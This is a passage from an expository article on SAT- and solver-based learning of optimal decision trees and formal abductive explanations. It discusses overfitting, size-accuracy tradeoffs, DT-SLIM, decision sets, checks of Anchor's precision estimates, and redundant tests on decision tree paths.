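Faster solvers do not make perfect trees more accurate. Training data usually contain errors and chance patterns, and a tree that must classify every example correctly needs extra nodes to reproduce them. Those nodes can make its predictions on new data worse (overfitting).

Hu and colleagues designed their MaxSAT version of the 2018 encoding to avoid this. The clauses for the tree's shape, features and classes remain hard, so every solution must satisfy them. Each training example adds one soft clause, which a solution may violate by misclassifying that example. The solver therefore finds a tree with the fewest training errors for a given number of nodes.

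This let them observe overfitting. They trained on 5%, 10% or 20% of a dataset and tested on the rest, repeating each split with ten random seeds. They started with three nodes and increased the size until the tree classified every training example correctly. That final tree was also a smallest tree in the 2018 paper's sense. On the Cancer data, trees that made some training errors did better on the test examples than the tree that made none. The effect was weaker on other datasets, but test accuracy almost always levelled off while training accuracy kept rising.

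The levelling off also appears in a separate experiment on the same data that limited tree depth. Raising the limit from two to four increased training accuracy from 94.9% to 97.4%, while test accuracy stayed at 93.9%.

Tests by Staus and colleagues support the same conclusion. Witty's trees were only a little smaller than the perfect trees built by CART and Weka. YaDT, a greedy program that doesn't require a perfect fit, produced much smaller trees than Witty, with similar accuracy on test data. If the aim is a short, readable model, allowing some errors can save more nodes than finding the smallest tree that fits perfectly.

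Perfect fit still makes sense when the table is a specification rather than a sample of noisy cases. Hosu gives the example of a conveyor belt that must cut its power whenever its sensors show certain patterns. Misclassifying even one row could injure someone, and a smaller tree is easier for an auditor to check.

### Trading errors against size

Most current methods for optimal trees allow errors. Some set a limit on depth or size, and others minimise a combined cost,

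error rate + *α* · number of leaves,

where the user chooses *α*. With *α* = 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point.

Dynamic programming suits these objectives because the best left subtree doesn't depend on the right one once a test has divided the examples. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a dynamic-programming solver called DL8.5 usually proved its depth-three trees optimal within seconds. The MaxSAT solver rarely finished a proof at that depth within 15 minutes, although its trees were often nearly as accurate. But DL8.5 needed far more memory and ran out on two of the 15 datasets at depth four.

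*Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, 2026) reports that methods using SAT or mixed-integer programming (which describes the tree with equations and inequalities) often do not scale beyond a few hundred examples and shallow trees. Dynamic programming can handle hundreds of thousands of examples, but its speed usually depends on reducing numeric features to a small set of yes/no questions.

Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, made the dynamic-programming solver STreeD up to 121 times faster by merging examples that are identical on a chosen set of features and giving each merged example a weight. Merging doesn't change the best tree for those features, but their program for choosing the features may exclude some that the best overall tree needs. For regression trees, which predict numbers instead of classes, Heredia Galleguillos,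 Chumpitaz-Flores and Hua (2025), in *RS-ORT*, handled two million examples in four hours and proved a bound on how far the result could be from optimal.

Trees that are optimal in this sense can also overfit if their size limit is too high. van der Linden and colleagues therefore chose the limit by testing different values on data kept out of training. On 109 real datasets, the resulting trees were on average smaller and more accurate than greedy ones, and less prone to overfitting. Earlier studies that found the opposite had often tuned the size of the greedy trees but not that of the optimal ones. The optimal trees remained smaller as the training data grew. Without a depth limit, greedy trees matched or exceeded the optimal trees' accuracy, but they never became as small. The perfect trees of the 2018 paper can't be tuned this way, because the training data alone determine their size.

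### Using SAT on parts of a large tree

On full datasets, the 2018 encoding rarely finishes. In *SAT-based Decision Tree Learning for Large Data Sets*, Schidler and Szeider (2024) gave several encodings six hours on each of 69 datasets, most of them split into five parts for cross-validation. The 2018 encoding solved every part of 12 datasets. The encoding by Shati and colleagues solved 36, but it minimises depth, which is easier. When it also had to minimise the number of nodes at that depth, it solved 27.

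Schidler and Szeider therefore use SAT to improve a greedy tree piece by piece. Their program, DT-SLIM, selects a subtree small enough for the solver and looks for a shallower one that correctly classifies every example the old one did. If it finds one, it replaces the old subtree and moves on to another part of the tree. Every replacement preserves the tree's training accuracy, but the final tree is not guaranteed to be the smallest or shallowest possible.

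They tested DT-SLIM on 32 datasets that no encoding had solved, the largest with 78,095 examples, and allowed it up to 12 hours per run. On a dataset of 60,000 examples, it cut a C4.5 tree from 693 nodes to 309 and from depth 33 to 24, while test accuracy stayed at 0.98. It reduced almost all the C4.5 trees but did less well with CART trees, which are more balanced initially.

Some trees gained nodes, because the program reduces depth first and a shallower tree may need more nodes. One C4.5 tree went from 3,120 nodes to 4,219 before time ran out. Accuracy was mostly stable, although on one small dataset it fell from 0.74 to 0.61. All these trees were unpruned. When Schidler and Szeider pruned them, removing branches unlikely to help on new data, they were often both simpler and more accurate than greedy trees that were only pruned.

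## From small trees to formal explanations

The 2018 method uses a solver during training to produce a tree small enough for people to read. Another approach leaves the model unchanged, even if nobody can read it, and uses a solver to compute a guaranteed reason for each prediction. Three of the four authors adopted this approach later in 2018. When researchers applied it to decision trees, they found that paths often include tests that are unnecessary for the prediction, even in the smallest possible tree.

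### Decision sets and other readable models

In 2018 the same four authors also published a SAT method for learning decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. An input may match several rules, which causes a conflict if they predict different classes. If it matches none, a default class may apply. A 2021 survey by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues, *Reasoning-Based Learning of Interpretable ML Models*, describes the method. As with trees, a program runs the solver for one size after another, but here size is the number of rules. Because a few rules can still be long, a further step minimises the total number of conditions across the rules.

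The survey includes a tree that the 2018 tree method learned from data on Titanic passengers. It tests whether a passenger travelled third class, was an adult and was female. The path for adult men outside third class uses all three tests and predicts that they died. A later method learned a decision set with the same training accuracy that covers these men with a shorter rule: "if adult and not female, then did not survive". The rule can leave out third class because the tree predicts death for adult men in every class. In total, the tree's four paths contain nine conditions, and the set's four rules contain seven.

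A smaller model doesn't always give shorter explanations. In a decision list, the rules have a fixed order and the first one that matches decides the class. Ignatiev and colleagues report that perfect decision lists are typically smaller than perfect decision sets, but the lists' explanations are longer on average. Explaining a prediction from the fifth rule also requires explaining why the first four did not apply.

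### Computing a reason for a prediction

In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) presented a method for explaining any model that can be written as a set of constraints. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) traces the start of the field of formal explanation to this paper and to work by Shih, Choi and Darwiche from the same period.

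Let κ be the function that the model computes, **v** an input and *c* = κ(**v**) its predicted class. A set *X* of features is sufficient for the prediction if

for every input **x**: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *X*, then κ(**x**) = *c*.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. "Every input" means every possible combination of feature values, including those that don't occur in the data.

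To find such a set, the program starts with all the feature values of the input. It drops one value, and the solver searches for an input that agrees with the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the program leaves the value out; otherwise it puts the value back. After one check per feature, every remaining value is necessary. A different order of removal may lead to a smaller set, and finding the smallest set is much harder.

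The authors tested this on neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The constraints include a yes/no variable for each neuron that selects between these two cases, so a mixed-integer programming solver can reason about the network exactly.

On 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features, the solver usually found an abductive explanation in under a second. These explanations still kept 60% of the features on average, and all of them for some inputs. The smallest possible explanations kept 53% on average, but on three datasets the program could not compute them for every example within 30 minutes.

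Ignatiev and colleagues also compared their results with those of Shih, Choi and Darwiche for the voting record of a member of the US Congress. For four neural networks, three to five of the 16 votes were enough to guarantee the prediction "Republican", while the smallest explanations for a Bayesian network classifier contained nine. Because the models differ, this comparison does not show that either explanation method is better.

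Handwritten digits were harder to explain. Each image has 784 pixels, and an explanation took 53 seconds on average and kept 64% of them, or about 500. The program removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so the explanations for two sample digits consisted mostly of the bottom of the image. The authors acknowledge that such an explanation is logically correct but may give a person no useful hint about the prediction. Removing pixels in a different order produced more natural-looking explanations.

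### Testing heuristic explanations

Most explanation tools don't offer this kind of guarantee. One of them, Anchor, produces a rule such as "white and male" for a prediction that someone earns over $50,000, along with an estimate of the rule's precision, the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same prediction. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked these estimates in a 2019 paper, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using a program that approximately counts the satisfying assignments of a formula. For each rule, they counted all matching inputs and those that also got the prediction, then divided the second count by the first.

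They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1, because these translate efficiently into propositional logic. They computed rules for 300 inputs from each of three datasets. Anchor's average estimate was about 0.99 on all three.

| Dataset | Average gap, all matching inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
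| Adult (income) | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Nearby inputs are those that match the rule and differ from the original input in at most half of the other features. Anchor's estimates were still too high for these inputs, although the gaps were smaller.

The check has two weaknesses. With the settings used, the counting program guarantees only an 80% probability that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which the typical error was about 4%. The count also gives every combination of feature values equal weight. They call any combination plausible in the income data, but the features include being a husband, being married and being male, so the count may include unmarried husbands. Part of the gap may therefore come from inputs that could not describe a real person.

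### Redundant tests in the smallest trees

In their paper on abduction, Ignatiev and colleagues still held that one can read explanations directly from decision trees, and that the remaining task was to make the trees small. The hiking tree is already a counterexample, as one can easily check by hand, though Narodytska and colleagues did not examine it in this way.

Example e7 has a concert but no lecture, so it follows the path Lecture = 0, Concert = 1 to "no hike". If we fix only Concert = 1, an input with a lecture goes straight to a "no hike" leaf, and an input without one reaches "no hike" after the Concert test. The concert alone guarantees the prediction, so the abductive explanation is {Concert} and the Lecture test is redundant.

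The only other five-node tree that fits the data tests Concert first. In that tree, the path Concert = 0, Lecture = 1 leads to "no hike", although Lecture = 1 alone is enough for that prediction. Every smallest tree for this table therefore has a redundant test on one of its three paths.

The hiking tree predicts "no hike" exactly when there is a lecture or a concert. More generally, the OR of *m* yes/no features is 1 when at least one of them is 1. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that every tree that computes this function exactly has a path with *m* tests where one would be enough.

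The proof assumes that the tree never tests a feature that can no longer affect the answer. If the feature tested at the root is 1, the answer is positive whatever the other features are, so that branch ends in a positive leaf. On the other branch, the answer is the OR of the remaining *m* − 1 features, and the same reasoning applies to the next test. The tree must therefore be a single chain of *m* tests. An input reaches the last positive leaf after *m* − 1 zeros and a 1, but the 1 alone guarantees the prediction.

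Minimising the tree's size doesn't help, since every order of the features gives a chain with 2*m* + 1 nodes. The worst path may be rare. With ten features and all inputs equally likely, only one input in 1,024 reaches the last positive leaf, but nearly half still follow a path with at least one redundant test.

Some trees have no redundant tests, such as the four-leaf tree for "exactly one of two features equals 1", where every prediction depends on both values. Izza and colleagues proved that a tree has no redundant tests only if the conditions on every path are a minimal reason for that path's prediction, and they expect such trees to be very rare in practice.

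### How common redundant tests are

To see how often this happens, Izza and colleagues analysed trees that other researchers had published as examples. In the four trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that trade training errors against the number of leaves, between 55% and 75% of paths had at least one redundant test. The table also shows trees from BinOCT, which uses integer programming, and from the greedy learner CART.

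| Dataset | Program | Nodes | Redundant paths | Share of possible inputs on those paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk1 | OSDT | 13 | 57% | 41% |
| Tic-tac-toe | OSDT | 15 | 75% | 37% |
| Compas | OSDT | 9 | 60% | 37% |
| Monk2 | GOSDT | 17 | 55% | 48% |
| Monk1 | BinOCT | 13 | 28% | 11% |
| Tic-tac-toe | BinOCT | 15 | 75% | 75% |
| Monk2 | CART | 31 | 62% | 22% |

One path in the OSDT tree for tic-tac-toe tests five squares, but Xs in the top-right and bottom-right squares are enough to determine the prediction.

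These are only a few small trees, and none of them came from the 2018 encoding. But the proof applies to that encoding too, and the encoding's Titanic tree has the same fault, since the path for adult men outside third class doesn't need the class test. The share of inputs affected is usually lower than the share of paths, because redundant paths tend to be long and long paths cover fewer inputs.

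A larger experiment used 67 datasets and two tree learners, ITI and a commercial program called Interpretable AI. On average, 47% of the paths in ITI's trees were redundant, and these paths covered 38% of possible inputs. For Interpretable AI, whose trees had at most six levels of tests, the figures were 32% and 20%. The most extreme cases came from deep trees. On a thyroid dataset, one of ITI's paths had 40 tests, while its abductive explanations had five or six features. Some of that difference is probably because the path tests the same numeric feature repeatedly, as paths in ITI's trees often do.

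### Removing the redundant tests

Removing redundant tests from an explanation is much easier than learning the smallest tree. For each leaf with a different class, the program records which features on the path have values that rule that leaf out. An explanation must keep at least one of these features for every such leaf. The program goes through the features on the path and drops each one if the remaining features still rule out all of these leaves.

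In the hiking example, the only leaf whose class differs from that of the path Lecture = 0, Concert = 1 is "hike", which requires Lecture = 0 and Concert = 0. The path conflicts with that leaf only on Concert, so the explanation keeps Concert = 1 and drops Lecture = 0.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proved a related result in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019). They define a counterexample to a prediction as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different prediction. Every explanation of a prediction differs from every counterexample to it in the value of at least one feature. In the hiking tree, for example, the explanation for "hike" is Lecture = 0 and Concert = 0, and the two counterexamples are Lecture = 1 and Concert = 1. Given all the counterexamples, one can compute all the explanations, and vice versa.

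Removing the redundancy from a single path takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. In the experiments by Izza and colleagues, removing it took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI, compared with 70 seconds to learn a tree. The tree doesn't change, so its predictions stay the same. As with neural networks, the resulting explanation is minimal but not always the smallest possible, and finding the smallest is NP-hard even for trees.

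### Are decision trees interpretable?

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not be considered interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. Their argument depends largely on that condition, and they acknowledge that interpretability is subjective and has no rigorous definition. Their experiments measured explanation length, not how well people understood the trees.

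A redundant path is still a valid reason. The hiking tree does predict "no hike" whenever there is a concert and no lecture, but a reader may wrongly think the absence of a lecture mattered. Izza and colleagues give the example of a physician who is distracted by unnecessary conditions and misses the symptoms crucial to a diagnosis.

But abductive explanations can mislead in a similar way, because one prediction may have many of them. In one of ITI's trees, a path with ten tests had 39 explanations of two to four features each. Someone who saw only one of these might wrongly conclude that the other features were irrelevant. Each prediction has only one path, which shows how the tree reached it.

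Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made a broader case for interpretable models in 2019, arguing that people making high-stakes decisions should use them instead of trying to explain black boxes. The 2018 paper's claim covers only small trees. In the 2021 survey, Ignatiev and colleagues add that solver-based learning can impose further requirements on the whole model, such as a measure of fairness, which an explanation of one prediction can't do.

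The evidence on redundancy only slightly weakens this case. Anyone looking at the whole hiking tree can see that a concert always means no hike. Redundant tests are harder to see in larger trees, but a program can find them almost instantly. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, explaining a neural network's prediction for one digit took close to a minute and left about 500 pixels to interpret, even though the networks had at most 20 hidden neurons. Redundancy is a stronger objection to treating the path as the final explanation than to using a tree. Izza and colleagues present their algorithms as a complement to any method of learning trees.

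Another objection is that abductive explanations must hold for every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, which can make them longer than necessary. For example, a tree trained on the income data might need both "husband" and "married" in an explanation, just to rule out unmarried husbands. But paths would still contain redundant tests if impossible inputs were excluded. Features that guarantee a prediction for all inputs also guarantee it for the realistic ones, so excluding the impossible ones can only reveal more redundancy. It could change the share of cases affected, since the published percentages count all combinations equally. Izza and colleagues describe a version of their method that accepts rules about which inputs are possible and still runs in polynomial time if the rules have a suitable logical form.
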